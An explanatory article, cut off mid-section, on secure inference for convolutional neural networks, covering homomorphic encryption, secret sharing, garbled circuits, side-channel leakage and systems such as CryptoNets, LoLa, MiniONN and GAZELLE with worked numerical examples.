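# Secure inference for convolutional neural networks: encrypted computation and side-channel protection

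## What secure inference protects, and the tools it uses

Secure inference means running a trained neural network while hiding the input, the network's weights or both from parties who should not see them. Much of the research concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), long the standard for classifying images, and it comes from two communities that mostly publish separately. Cryptographers design protocols that keep the data encrypted, or split between parties, throughout the computation. Hardware-security researchers measure what a chip reveals through its power use or electromagnetic emissions while it runs a network, and look for ways to prevent these leaks. Cryptographic protection is slow. *Towards Zero Rotation and Beyond* (Cai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading protocols take roughly 100 to 400 seconds to process one image on ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer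 network. Without protection, an ordinary computer takes well under a second.

### Who attacks, and for what

Suppose a hospital wants to run a scan through a company's diagnostic neural network. The hospital is not allowed to share the scan, and the company has spent too much on the network to give out a copy. The hospital is called the client, and the company is called the server. A secure protocol should give the hospital a diagnosis without the company learning anything new.

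*GAZELLE* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) describes the same conflict with the roles reversed. A hospital has trained a network to predict diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from retinal images, and wants to sell the predictions. Publishing the network would end the sales and might reveal details about the patients whose images it was trained on. If the hospital ran an ordinary web service instead, its machines would hold other people's medical images, and it would be liable for them after a breach.

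Now suppose the company sells a camera with its network built in. The customer can open the case, solder on a probe and feed the network any picture while recording the power it draws. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) include drones and autonomous vehicles among the devices in this position, because companies increasingly run networks on the device to avoid delay and keep user data out of the cloud. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) point out in *CSI Neural Network* that a competitor may steal a network because it lacks the data to train its own or can't find equally good settings for a large network. The weights can also carry traces of the training data, which matters if the network was trained on medical records.

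Secure inference protocols are designed for either semi-honest or malicious parties. A semi-honest party follows the protocol exactly but studies every message it receives. A semi-honest server, for instance, might try to work out the client's scan. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. A malicious client might send malformed messages in the hope that the replies disclose the model's weights. A survey by Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, found that most studies assume semi-honest parties, mainly because the resulting protocols are faster, though they call the malicious model more realistic.

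Some systems divide the client's data among extra servers run by separate organisations. This saves a great deal of work, but the servers can recover the data if enough of them collude. Other systems rely on an enclave, a region of a processor whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. If an attacker has physical access, the main concern is protecting the weights and the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers). The inputs can also be at risk, and Batina and colleagues recovered them from a single measurement when they already knew the network.

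Secure inference rarely hides everything. The protocol of Juvekar and colleagues conceals the weights, the filter sizes and even which layers are convolutions, but the client learns the number of layers and the size of each, and the server learns the size of the image. Padding the network with dummy layers and values would disguise its dimensions but would require more computation.

### The layers of a convolutional network

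A greyscale image is one grid of numbers, and a colour image is three. Each grid is called a channel. The layers inside a CNN usually have more channels, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs.

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel or filter, across a channel. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. For one channel X and kernel W, the output at position (i, j) is the sum of W[m, n] · X[i+m, j+n] over all kernel positions (m, n). A layer with several channels has a separate kernel for each pair of input and output channels, and it computes each output channel by adding the results over the input channels.

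Suppose a 3×3 convolution maps 16 input channels to 16 output channels on a 32×32 image, with zeros around the border so that the output is the same size as the input. Each output value is a sum of 16 × 9 = 144 products. There are 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 output values, so the layer needs 16,384 × 144 = 2,359,296 multiplications. It has only 2,304 different weights because it uses the same kernels at every position in the image.

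Batch normalisation, which makes deep networks easier to train, shifts and scales each channel by stored constants. After training, it adds almost no computation because the server can merge these constants into the weights of the preceding convolution. ReLU, the most common activation function, replaces negative values with zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Pooling shrinks the image by reducing each small window, say 2×2, to its largest value (max pooling) or its average. A fully connected layer, typically the last, computes each output as a weighted sum of all its inputs plus a constant called the bias. In a classifier, these outputs are the scores of the possible classes.

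Put together into a small network with ten classes, the layers need the following work.

| Layer | Output values | Multiplications | Comparisons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3×3 convolution, 16 to 16 channels | 16,384 | 2,359,296 | 0 |
| Batch normalisation, merged | 16,384 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU | 16,384 | 0 | 16,384 |
| 2×2 max pooling | 4,096 | 0 | 12,288 |
| Fully connected, ten classes | 10 | 40,960 | 0 |

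The right-hand column, which hardly matters on an ordinary processor, matters a great deal under encryption, because the methods that multiply efficiently are bad at comparing, and vice versa. The two columns also grow at different rates. Going from 16 to 32 channels on both sides of the convolution quadruples the multiplications to 9,437,184 but only doubles the ReLUs. Juvekar and colleagues built their system on this difference, using homomorphic encryption for the linear layers (convolutional and fully connected) and garbled circuits for the non-linear ones (ReLU and max pooling).

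### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets anyone who holds encryptions of 3 and 4 produce an encryption of 7 or of 12, without the decryption key and without learning any of the numbers. Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues, in *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption*, trace the idea to 1978 and the first construction that allows arbitrary computations to 2009. For a convolution, the client encrypts the image and keeps the key. The server multiplies the encrypted pixels by its own weights, which it can leave unencrypted, and adds the products. The result is still encrypted, and only the client can decrypt it.

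A ciphertext, or encrypted message, holds thousands of numbers in positions called slots. The system of Juvekar and colleagues has 2,048 slots per ciphertext. Many later systems use CKKS, a scheme for approximate real numbers. *Orion* (Ebel, Garimella and Reagen, 2025) gives typical CKKS vector lengths of 2^14 to 2^17, and the shortest, 16,384, would hold the entire input of the example convolution. A single addition or multiplication acts on all slots at once, each slot separately. The method is usable only because of this parallelism. With 2,048 slots, the example's 2,359,296 multiplications shrink to 1,152 homomorphic ones.

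A convolution has to add up neighbouring pixels, but these sit in different slots, and homomorphic addition only adds values in the same slot. The server must therefore first shift the contents of the ciphertext, an operation called rotation. To add up the four slots [3, 1, 4, 2], it rotates them by two places to get [4, 2, 3, 1] and adds this to the original, giving [7, 3, 7, 3]. It then rotates the result by one place and adds again, which leaves 10 in every slot. Adding up 2,048 slots this way takes 11 rotations.

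Rotations are slow. The client's key can't decrypt a rotated ciphertext, so the server has to convert it back using auxiliary keys from the client, a step known as key switching. Juvekar and colleagues measured 5 microseconds for an addition, 10 for a multiplication by unencrypted weights and 268 for a rotation. In the example, the 16 channels fill eight ciphertexts of 2,048 slots, and a 3×3 kernel needs eight shifted copies of each besides the original, which makes 64 rotations. By these timings, the 1,152 multiplications take about 12 milliseconds and the 64 rotations, done one by one, about 17. Adding up channels that share a ciphertext takes more rotations. Much of the later research is about arranging the slots so that fewer rotations are needed.

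The security of the efficient schemes, including CKKS and its exact-integer counterpart BFV, depends on the difficulty of the ring learning with errors (ring-LWE) problem. The problem is to distinguish many pairs of the form (a, a·s + e), where a is random, s is a fixed secret and e is a small random error, from pairs that are random throughout. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm against some versions of the problem, but a panel of cryptographers judged the algorithm far from practical against current US encryption standards in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

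The error e, or noise, protects the message but also limits how much computation can be done on a ciphertext. Adding two ciphertexts adds their noise, a rotation adds some more, and a multiplication magnifies the existing noise. Decryption rounds the noise away, which works only while the noise stays below a bound. In the system of Juvekar and colleagues, fresh noise has a standard deviation of 4 and the bound is about 2^39. One multiplication by a vector of weights can enlarge the noise by a factor of up to about 2^25, so two in a row could exceed the bound. The system limits this growth by cutting the weights into smaller pieces, which requires more multiplications.

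The important measure is multiplicative depth, the number of multiplications that must be done one after another. Computing x⁸ by multiplying by x one factor at a time has depth seven, while squaring three times gives the same result at depth three. In CKKS, a ciphertext starts with a set number of levels, and each multiplication uses one up. More levels mean larger ciphertexts and slower operations, so the number of levels is limited in practice.

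Bootstrapping refreshes a ciphertext that has no room for further multiplications. In Craig Gentry's 2009 construction, the server receives an encrypted copy of the decryption key and runs the decryption procedure under encryption. This produces a new ciphertext of the same message that can be multiplied further. *Homomorphic Encryption* (2013) recounts that Gentry began with a scheme that could handle only shallow computations, then simplified ("squashed") the decryption procedure until the scheme could evaluate it. Later schemes based on ring-LWE need no squashing, according to *A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption* (2022). A scheme that can bootstrap is fully homomorphic (FHE), meaning that it can handle computations of any depth. Bootstrapping is very slow, and it also uses up levels. Ebel and colleagues report that it takes 13 to 15 levels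 in CKKS, and they chose their parameters so that ten remain afterwards, of which a convolution uses one.

ReLU is harder because additions and multiplications can only produce polynomials, and no polynomial equals max(0, x). One solution is to replace ReLU with a polynomial, either by retraining the network with a simple one such as x² or by approximating ReLU closely with one of high degree, which uses up levels. The other is to use a different tool for the comparison.

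### Shares, oblivious transfer and garbled circuits

Additive secret sharing splits a number into random-looking parts. Working modulo 16, the server might hold 12 and the client 11 as shares of 7, because 12 + 11 = 23, which is 7 modulo 16. The client's 11 is compatible with every secret from 0 to 15, so on its own it reveals nothing. The server and client can add two shared numbers without exchanging messages. If they also hold 3 and 2 as shares of 5, the server computes 12 + 3 = 15 and the client computes 11 + 2 = 13, which are shares of 7 + 5 = 12.

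Multiplication requires the client and server to exchange messages. The server can multiply its own share by a weight, but the client's share must be multiplied by the same weight without the client learning it. Comparisons are also difficult, because one share doesn't reveal a number's sign. For example, if shares are added modulo 16 and the numbers from 8 to 15 stand for negatives, the shares 12 and 11 give 7, which is positive, while 12 and 15 give 11, which stands for −5.

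Oblivious transfer (OT) can bridge such gaps. The sender puts in two messages and the receiver puts in a choice, 0 or 1. The receiver gets the chosen message and learns nothing about the other, and the sender does not learn the choice. The two parties can use this to multiply a private bit by a private number and end up with shares of the product. For example, working modulo 16, a sender with the number 5 picks a random number, 9, and offers the messages 9 and 9 + 5 = 14. The sender keeps −9, which equals 7, as its share. A receiver whose bit is 1 gets 14, and the shares add up to 5. A receiver whose bit is 0 gets 9, and the shares add up to 0. Longer numbers take one transfer per bit. Each transfer on its own would require slow public-key cryptography, but a technique called OT extension turns a small number of transfers into as many as a protocol needs.

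A garbled circuit lets two parties compute any function they can write as a circuit of logic gates, revealing the result but not the values in between. One party, the garbler, supplies the encrypted circuit and its own input bits, and the other, the evaluator, supplies its own bits. For each wire, the garbler draws two random labels, one meaning 0 and one meaning 1, and it turns each gate into a small encrypted table. The evaluator holds one label per wire, which lets it open only one row of each table. That row gives it the label for the next wire but not the label's meaning. The evaluator gets the labels for its own input by oblivious transfer, so the garbler never sees that input. Each garbled circuit can be used only once, because a second set of labels would let the evaluator open more rows.

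To apply ReLU to a shared value, the circuit adds the two shares, checks the sign and returns the result as fresh shares. Multiplication needs a much larger circuit. The schoolbook method for two 20-bit numbers uses 400 AND gates for the partial products alone, and each AND gate requires 32 bytes of communication in the garbling scheme that Juvekar and colleagues used. At that rate, the example convolution would require about 30 gigabytes of communication.

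In their measurements, a 3×3 convolution from 32 to 32 channels on a 32×32 image, with four times the multiplications of the example, took 195 milliseconds under homomorphic encryption. Garbled circuits for 10,000 ReLUs took 1.3 seconds once the input had arrived, and needed about 71 megabytes of traffic, including the preparation. At that rate, the 16,384 ReLUs of the example would need around 2.1 seconds and 116 megabytes, far more than the convolution that produces their inputs. However, Cai and colleagues attribute over 90 percent of the total resources used in inference to the linear layers, so the balance depends on the network, the protocol and the connection.

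These mixed protocols require the client to stay online and exchange messages at every layer. With fully homomorphic encryption, the client sends one encrypted input and waits for one encrypted answer. According to Zeng and colleagues, this requires less communication but much more computation.

### What leaks outside the protocol

A protocol's security proof covers the messages the parties exchange, but not the hardware that runs the protocol. A side channel is any observable effect of a computation, outside its intended inputs and outputs, that gives information about it. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists timing, power consumption, electromagnetic emission and patterns of access to the processor's cache. These effects leak information because hardware behaves slightly differently for different data. In the simplest model, a chip's power draw rises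 with the number of ones in the value it is handling, so it draws more power for 0111 than for 1000. *Guess My Weight* (2026) cites earlier attacks in which timing revealed the activation function, and power or electromagnetic measurements revealed the types of layers or the input. Qaiss and colleagues still regard exact recovery of all the weights of a realistic network as an open problem.

Cryptographic protocols hide the input during the computation, but they cannot stop the output from leaking information, because the output has to be delivered. It reveals information about the scan to whoever reads the diagnosis, and about the network to the client. The fully connected layer in the table is an extreme example. If that layer were the whole network, and a client could submit any input and see all ten scores, an input of zeros would return the ten biases. An input with a single 1 and zeros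 elsewhere would then reveal ten weights, once the client subtracted the biases. After 4,097 queries the client would have the complete layer, even if every message were properly encrypted.

ReLUs make this much harder but not impossible. Qaiss and colleagues describe attacks that search for the inputs at which individual ReLUs switch between zero and non-zero, then calculate the weights from those points. So far the attacks have worked on fairly small networks, and they rely on high-precision outputs, typically 64-bit numbers. The company can give such a client less information by returning only the name of the winning class or by limiting the number of queries, but it has to add these precautions itself, separately from the encryption.

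## Networks redesigned to run entirely under encryption, 2014–2019

Homomorphic encryption cannot compute ReLU or max pooling, so between 2014 and 2019 several groups built networks that used polynomials and plain sums instead. The server can run the whole network on an encrypted image and return an encrypted answer, with no help from the client along the way. These networks worked very well on handwritten digits and much less well on harder images.

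### Crypto-Nets and the scheme it set out to replace

Orlandi, Piva and Barni (2007), in *Oblivious Neural Network Computing via Homomorphic Encryption*, had left the activation functions to the client. In their scheme, the server computes a layer's weighted sums under encryption and sends them to the client, which decrypts them, applies the activation function and returns the encrypted results for the next layer. A client that sees the sums for inputs of its own choosing can work out the server's weights, so the server processes the neurons in random order. Orlandi and colleagues paid particular attention to clients that submit fake data.

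*Crypto-Nets* (Xie, Bilenko and colleagues, 2014) considered repeated exchanges between client and server impractical. Each exchange adds delay and work for the client, and the paper argued that the scheme still leaked information about the network. It proposed instead that the client send one encrypted input and receive one encrypted answer, which required the network to be expressed as a polynomial.

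Their proof that this is possible relies on the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, under which polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. ReLU and max pooling are continuous, so a network built from them is continuous. But the theorem puts no limit on the polynomial's degree, and high degrees require more computation. If each layer has degree d, a network of l layers has degree d^l, because degrees multiply when one polynomial feeds into another. With cubic activations, two layers give degree 9 and ten layers give 59,049. Multiplicative depth grows by only a fixed amount per layer, but without bootstrapping the server has to choose in advance encryption parameters large enough for the whole depth.

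Xie and colleagues advised keeping both d and l small. To reduce l, they suggested training a deep network, using it to label a large set of examples, and training a shallower, wider network on those examples. They did not build a working system. They also considered training on encrypted data and concluded that it was feasible only for small datasets or simple models, because the degree rises with every training step.

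### CryptoNets, layer by layer

Three of the same researchers helped build the first working version, described in *CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016). It ran a small convolutional network on encrypted 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection that became the usual benchmark in this field.

The client encrypts each pixel in a separate ciphertext, so an image takes 784 ciphertexts. Because neighbouring pixels are in different ciphertexts, the server can compute a convolution without rotations, by multiplying the ciphertexts by its unencrypted weights and adding the products. The first layer has five 5×5 kernels that move two pixels at a time, which gives 5 × 13 × 13 = 845 output values, each in its own ciphertext.

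For the activation, the server next squares each value instead of applying ReLU, multiplying the ciphertext by itself. Squaring takes the least computation of any non-linear polynomial, with a multiplicative depth of one. The server can't swap squares into a network trained with ReLU, so it has to train the network with squares from the start, on unencrypted data.

Scaled average pooling replaces max pooling. It adds up the values in each window without dividing, so a 3×3 window gives nine times the average, and the later weights can absorb the factor of nine. Pooling therefore requires only additions and uses no multiplicative depth. The first pooling layer is followed by another convolution, another pooling layer and a fully connected layer with 100 outputs. The network then applies its second squaring step to those outputs, and a final layer produces ten outputs, one per digit.

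Chou, Beal and colleagues (2018), in *Faster CryptoNets*, counted the operations in each stage and listed them with the running times.

| Stage | Output values | Multiplications by weights | Squares | Seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First convolution | 845 | 20,956 | 0 | 30.0 |
| First activation | 845 | 0 | 845 | 81.0 |
| Pooling, convolution, pooling, fully connected | 100 | 274,896 | 0 | 127.0 |
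| Second activation | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |
| Fully connected, ten classes | 10 | 990 | 0 | 1.6 |

The third row contains only linear operations, so the server merges them into a single table of 845 × 100 weights before it starts. This reduces the number of multiplications from 274,896 to 84,500, and the merged step takes 127 seconds. The merged network has a multiplicative depth of five, from three layers of weights and two of squares.

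By these figures, squaring a value takes about 96 milliseconds, and multiplying by a weight takes about 1.5 milliseconds, including the addition that follows. The 945 squarings take up more than a third of the total time, although even the merged network has over 100 times as many multiplications by weights.

### One image or four thousand

Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues reported about 99 percent accuracy and around 59,000 predictions an hour on a single PC. *Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference* (Brutzkus, Elisha and Gilad-Bachrach, 2019) reports that one prediction takes 205 seconds. At that rate, a server making predictions one at a time would complete only 17 an hour.

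Each ciphertext has thousands of slots, and a single image uses only one slot in each. A client with more images can put the first pixel of every image into the first ciphertext, the second pixel of every image into the second, and so on. Processing the whole batch then takes as long as processing one image.

*nGraph-HE2* (Boemer, Costache and colleagues, 2019) lists the original system at 250 seconds per run and 16.4 images per second, which works out to about 4,100 images per run and 59,000 an hour. The 205-second figure comes from Brutzkus and colleagues, who reran the original code on a different computer. With the same number of images per run, that computer would process about 72,000 images an hour.

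All the images in a run must be encrypted under the same key, so in practice they must come from one client. A hospital with thousands of stored scans could fill the slots, but a patient with one scan would wait just as long and send just as much data with almost all the slots empty. Chou and colleagues put the encrypted input at 367.5 megabytes, which is about 90 kilobytes per image in a full run but a large amount for one small image of a digit.

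### A whole layer in one ciphertext

Brutzkus and colleagues designed LoLa (Low-Latency CryptoNets) for clients with a single image. It packs many values from that image into each ciphertext, so the server has to use rotations to add values that sit in different slots.

The basic operation is a dot product, the weighted sum that a neuron computes. Suppose one ciphertext holds the four inputs [2, 0, 3, 1] and the weights are [1, 4, 2, 5]. One multiplication gives the four products [2, 0, 6, 5]. The server rotates these by one place to get [5, 2, 0, 6] and adds the two vectors to get [7, 2, 6, 11]. It rotates this sum by two places to get [6, 11, 7, 2] and adds again. Every slot now contains the dot product, 13. The CryptoNets layout would have needed four ciphertexts and four multiplications, but no rotations.

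The new layout gains little with four inputs, because rotations are so slow. But for the 784 pixels of a digit, padded to 1,024, it needs only one multiplication and ten rotations. Boemer and colleagues measured 0.23 milliseconds for a multiplication by unencrypted numbers, 0.06 for an addition and 5.3 for a rotation by one step, in CKKS with medium-sized ciphertexts. By those timings, the dot product would take about 54 milliseconds in the new layout and 230 in the old one. The new layout would also need only one ciphertext in memory instead of 784.

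LoLa changes the arrangement of the slots from layer to layer. For the first convolution, the client prepares 25 ciphertexts, one for each position in the 5×5 kernel. The first holds the top-left pixel of each of the 169 windows that the kernel visits, the second holds the pixel next to it, and so on. The server multiplies each ciphertext by a single weight and adds the products, which gives all 169 outputs of a channel at once without a rotation. It does this for all five channels and merges the results into one ciphertext with four rotations. One multiplication then squares all 845 values, whereas CryptoNets needed one per value.

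For the fully connected layer, the server packs eight copies of the 845 values into the ciphertext. Each multiplication then works on eight of the 100 outputs, so 13 rounds are enough. The server gathers the outputs into one ciphertext, squares them with a single multiplication and computes the ten class scores as ten dot products.

The whole network takes 2.2 seconds, 93 times faster than the original CryptoNets, which took 205 seconds. Its accuracy is the same, at 98.95 percent. Brutzkus and colleagues gained a factor of about 8.2 by rewriting CryptoNets with a newer encryption library, better memory management and several processor threads, which cut its time to 24.8 seconds. The new packing layout accounts for the remaining factor of 11.2. The team also replaced the original encryption scheme, in which researchers had found weaknesses, with BFV at the standard 128-bit security level.

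The client does some of the work by copying pixels into 25 overlapping ciphertexts. If it sends the image as a single ciphertext, the server has to separate the pixels itself and the time rises to 7.2 seconds. A smaller network with only one squaring layer takes 0.29 seconds but is less accurate, at 96.92 percent.

LoLa gave up throughput for this speed. Boemer and colleagues give the following figures for MNIST networks with 98.95 percent accuracy, in a comparison that includes their own system, nGraph-HE2. The number of images per run is derived from the other two columns.

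| System | Images per run | Seconds per run | Images per second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CryptoNets, original | about 4,100 | 250 | 16.4 |
| CryptoNets, newer library | about 8,200 | 25.6 | 320 |
| LoLa | 1 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| nGraph-HE2 | about 4,100 | 2.05 | 1,998 |

In the last row, nGraph-HE2 uses the CryptoNets layout and is still slightly faster than LoLa on a single image. This doesn't show that the choice is unnecessary, because nGraph-HE2 ran on 24 threads of a 112-core server, while LoLa had eight cores. On one thread, nGraph-HE2 took 29.6 seconds. Much of its improvement came from rescaling less often. Rescaling brings CKKS numbers back to their normal size after a multiplication, and doing it once per layer output instead of after every product cut the single-thread time from 242.5 seconds to 29.6.

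LoLa's memory savings made it possible to test a harder dataset, CIFAR-10, which consists of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, such as animals and vehicles. The network that Brutzkus and colleagues trained for it has 16,268 values in its first hidden layer. Storing each value in its own ciphertext would require hundreds of gigabytes of memory. LoLa needed 12 gigabytes and took 730 seconds per image, with an accuracy of 74.1 percent.

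The second convolution took 711 seconds, almost all of that time. Its windows are so large that the server treats it as a fully connected layer with 4,075 outputs. Each output is a dot product over 16,384 slots and needs 14 rotations, so the layer needs about 57,000 rotations.

### Better polynomials and sparser weights

The square function differs from ReLU for negative inputs, where it rises instead of staying at zero. In *CryptoDL*, Hesamifard, Takabi and Ghasemi (2017) looked for low-degree polynomials that behave more like ReLU. Fitting a polynomial to ReLU directly gave poor results. On MNIST, a network reached only 40.28 percent accuracy with a Taylor approximation and 68.98 percent with a standard Chebyshev approximation, which spreads the error over a whole interval.

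They got better results by approximating the derivative of ReLU, because training depends on it. This derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, rises gradually from 0 to 1, so they fitted a polynomial to it and integrated that polynomial to get the activation function. This raised the accuracy to 98.52 percent, though the comparison somewhat favors the new polynomial, which had degree 3 while the others had degree 2. In a larger network, however, the method reached 99.52 percent, against 99.56 percent with ReLU itself.

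Hesamifard and colleagues reported close to 164,000 MNIST predictions an hour, but their running time of 320 seconds for the larger network and batch size of 8,192 work out to only about 92,000. On CIFAR-10, their network reached 91.5 percent accuracy with polynomial activations, measured on unencrypted images, down from 94.2 percent with the original activation function. An encrypted batch took 11,686 seconds, more than three hours.

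Chou and colleagues pruned the CryptoNets network, removing most of its weights, and rounded the rest to powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two takes little computation because their system encodes an integer as a polynomial whose coefficients are the integer's binary digits. The number 5, or 101 in binary, becomes x² + 1, while 8 becomes the single term x³. Multiplying a ciphertext by a single term takes one pass through the ciphertext's coefficients and avoids the more complicated algorithm for multiplying full polynomials.

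With the linear layers counted separately, the multiplications by weights fell from 296,842 to 23,952, and the time for one image fell from 249.6 seconds to 39.1. Accuracy dropped slightly, from 99.12 percent before pruning and rounding to 98.71 after. Some of the speed-up may be due to the newer encryption library and a different computer. Sparse weights don't reduce the 945 multiplications in the activation layers, where the server multiplies ciphertexts by each other, and these layers now took 26 of the 39 seconds. LoLa needed only two such multiplications because it squares a whole layer at once.

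### Why the approach stalled

All these networks were shallow. Chou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had eight convolutional layers but only three activation layers, the most their encryption parameters allowed. It had an accuracy of 76.72 percent and took 22,372 seconds, over six hours, to classify one image.

Each added layer slows all the others, because more depth requires a larger modulus (the number that sets the range of values inside a ciphertext), and a larger modulus weakens the encryption unless the polynomials are also longer. Boemer and colleagues found that going from two levels to eight raised the time to multiply two ciphertexts from 0.16 to 3.5 milliseconds, and the time for a one-step rotation from 1.1 to 30 milliseconds. The larger ciphertexts have four times as many slots, but this helps only if there is enough data to fill them.

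BFV has another problem: it works with exact integers and never rounds, so squaring a number roughly doubles its length. A 10-bit value can need 40 bits after being squared twice and more than 10,000 after being squared ten times, even before the weights enlarge it. CKKS avoids most of this growth by rounding, but Brutzkus and colleagues did not expect it to run deep networks efficiently either. Bootstrapping could have removed the limit on depth, but it was too slow at the time. Deep networks that depend on it came after 2020, and many of them approximate ReLU much more precisely.

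Even without encryption, deep networks that use x² as their activation function are hard to train. Squaring three times in a row turns 3 into 6,561 and 0.5 into about 0.004, so values tend to explode or vanish. The derivative of x² is 2x, which has no upper limit, while the derivative of ReLU never exceeds 1. Boemer and colleagues say that numerical overflow is common during training. Choosing the starting weights carefully and capping the size of each training step can help.

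This problem was almost invisible on MNIST, where Chou and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 99.17 percent with the square activation and 99.13 percent with ReLU. On CIFAR-10, with the eight-layer network, the square reached 59.88 percent and ReLU 86.76 percent. A quadratic fitted to ReLU recovered part of the difference, reaching 75.99 percent. CryptoDL's better result suggests that polynomials can come closer to ReLU's accuracy, but with a considerably longer running time.

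Two of the groups avoided the depth problem by moving most of the network to the client. The client runs the early layers, which come from a publicly available network, on its unencrypted image. It then encrypts only the resulting features, and the server applies the last few layers, which its operator wants to keep secret. Brutzkus and colleagues needed only a single linear layer on the server for a 101-class task, so the encrypted part took 0.16 seconds, with 81.6 percent accuracy. Chou and colleagues kept three activation layers on the server for a test with retinal scans, which took 1,590 seconds and reached 76.47 percent accuracy. The encrypted features of one scan took up 789 gigabytes. This arrangement doesn't help clients who need the server's computing power, and it protects only the part of the network that stays on the server.

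For their larger networks, Boemer and colleagues returned to the 2007 idea. Their server sends encrypted values to the client, who decrypts them, applies an ordinary ReLU and encrypts the results again. Fresh encryption restores the full number of levels at each ReLU, so three levels were enough to run MobileNetV2, a far deeper network, with its original activation functions. But the client again sees the network's intermediate values. They acknowledged this leak and presented the method as a placeholder until they could compute ReLU securely, for example with garbled circuits.

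## Splitting each layer between client and server, 2017–2020

CryptoNets and its successors gave up ReLU so that the server could compute on its own. Other researchers kept ReLU and had the client and server compute each layer together. This way, a company can offer a network it has already trained, at close to its original accuracy, but the client has to stay connected and exchange a lot of data. The 2007 scheme also relied on such exchanges, but its client saw the intermediate values. The protocols published from 2017 onwards split these values into shares, so neither party learns them. They all assume semi-honest parties, so their security proofs do not cover malicious clients.

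### Multiplying shared numbers

Mohassel and Zhang (2017) designed *SecureML* to let several organisations train a network on their combined data without showing it to each other. Each organisation splits its data into two additive shares and gives one to each of two servers, whose operators must not collude. The servers multiply shared numbers using multiplication triples, which the cryptographer Donald Beaver introduced in 1991.

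A triple consists of two random numbers, u and v, and their product, z = uv. The servers hold shares of all three but don't know any of them. To multiply two secrets, a and b, each server subtracts its share of u from its share of a, and its share of v from its share of b. They exchange the results, which gives both of them e = a − u and f = b − v. These differences reveal nothing about a and b because u and v are random. Since a = e + u and b = f + v, the product is

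ab = (e + u)(f + v) = ef + ev + fu + z.

Both servers know e and f, and they hold shares of u, v and z, so each can compute its share of the product by itself. Only one of them adds the term ef.

For example, suppose the servers work modulo 100 and want to multiply 7 by 5.

| Value | First server's share | Second server's share |
|---|---:|---:|
| a = 7 | 60 | 47 |
| b = 5 | 85 | 20 |
| u = 4 | 91 | 13 |
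| v = 3 | 31 | 72 |
| z = 12 | 55 | 57 |

The exchange gives both servers e = 3 and f = 2. The first server computes 6 + 3 × 31 + 2 × 91 + 55 = 336, which is 36 modulo 100. The second computes 3 × 72 + 2 × 13 + 57 = 299, which is 99. The two results add up to 135, which is 35 modulo 100, the correct answer.

The servers can use each triple only once. If they masked two secrets with the same u, subtracting the two values of e would reveal the difference between the secrets. Making a triple requires homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer, but the servers can do this before they receive any data. Mohassel and Zhang trained a small network of 266 neurons on 60,000 examples in 21,000 seconds, all but 653 of which were spent on this preparation. The servers used garbled circuits to compute the activation functions.

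Predictions need only one server if the client holds the other share. Liu, Juuti and colleagues (2017) built such a system in *Oblivious Neural Network Predictions via MiniONN transformations*, and it works with networks trained in the ordinary way. The server knows the weights, so the system can use a simpler kind of triple. For each row w of the weight matrix, the client and server prepare shares of the dot product w·r, where r is a random vector the client chooses. The client later uses r to mask its real input.

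Liu and colleagues also packed up to 4,096 numbers into each ciphertext, which reduces the number of homomorphic multiplications. For a layer with 784 inputs and 128 outputs, Mohassel and Zhang's method takes 100,352 of them, one per weight, while MiniONN takes 25.

Garbled circuits made up most of the remaining overhead. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven ReLU layers and 81.61 percent accuracy, one prediction took 472 seconds of preparation and 72 seconds once the image was available. The client and server exchanged 9.3 gigabytes. On a smaller network for MNIST, Liu and colleagues used narrower layers to cut the number of ReLUs to a quarter. The time after preparation fell from 5.7 seconds to 1.5, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

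### One layer of GAZELLE

GAZELLE (Juvekar et al., 2018) applies homomorphic encryption directly to the client's data, as CryptoNets does, but for only one linear layer at a time. The steps below trace one value through a convolution and a ReLU. All numbers are modulo 100, and those from 50 to 99 represent negatives. Suppose the convolution should give −5, which is written as 95.

1. The client encrypts its image and sends it to the server.
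2. The server multiplies the ciphertexts by its weights, rotates them and adds them up. It now has an encryption of 95, which it cannot read.
3. The server adds a random mask, 40, to the encrypted value and sends the result to the client. It keeps −40, which is 60, as its own share.
4. The client decrypts the message and gets 95 + 40 = 135, or 35. This is the client's share.
5. The client evaluates a garbled circuit that the server has prepared. The circuit adds the two shares, 35 and 60, to get 95. Because 95 stands for a negative number, the circuit replaces it with 0. It then adds a second random mask from the server, 72, so the client receives 72 and cannot tell what the ReLU returned.
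6. The client encrypts 72 and sends it to the server, which subtracts its mask under encryption. The server now has an encryption of 0, the input to the next layer.

The real system does this for thousands of values at once, with a 20-bit modulus. Max pooling works the same way but needs a larger circuit.

Sending the value through the client also removes the noise that the convolution built up in the ciphertext from step 2. When the client decrypts this ciphertext in step 4, it rounds the noise away and gets an exact whole number. The garbled circuit also works on whole numbers, so the ciphertext that the client makes in step 6 contains only the small amount of noise that any new encryption has, regardless of how many layers came before.

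As a result, the encryption only has to withstand the noise of one linear layer, and deeper networks don't need larger ciphertexts. Juvekar and colleagues call this an interactive form of bootstrapping. It is much faster than ordinary bootstrapping because the client has the key. Encryption takes 186 microseconds per ciphertext and decryption takes 125. The server also never multiplies two ciphertexts, and each number in a ciphertext fits in one 64-bit processor word.

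### Counting rotations

Rotations are the slowest part of step 2. The server multiplies a ciphertext by weights in one pass through its slots, but rotating the ciphertext means converting it several times between two representations with a variant of the fast Fourier transform.

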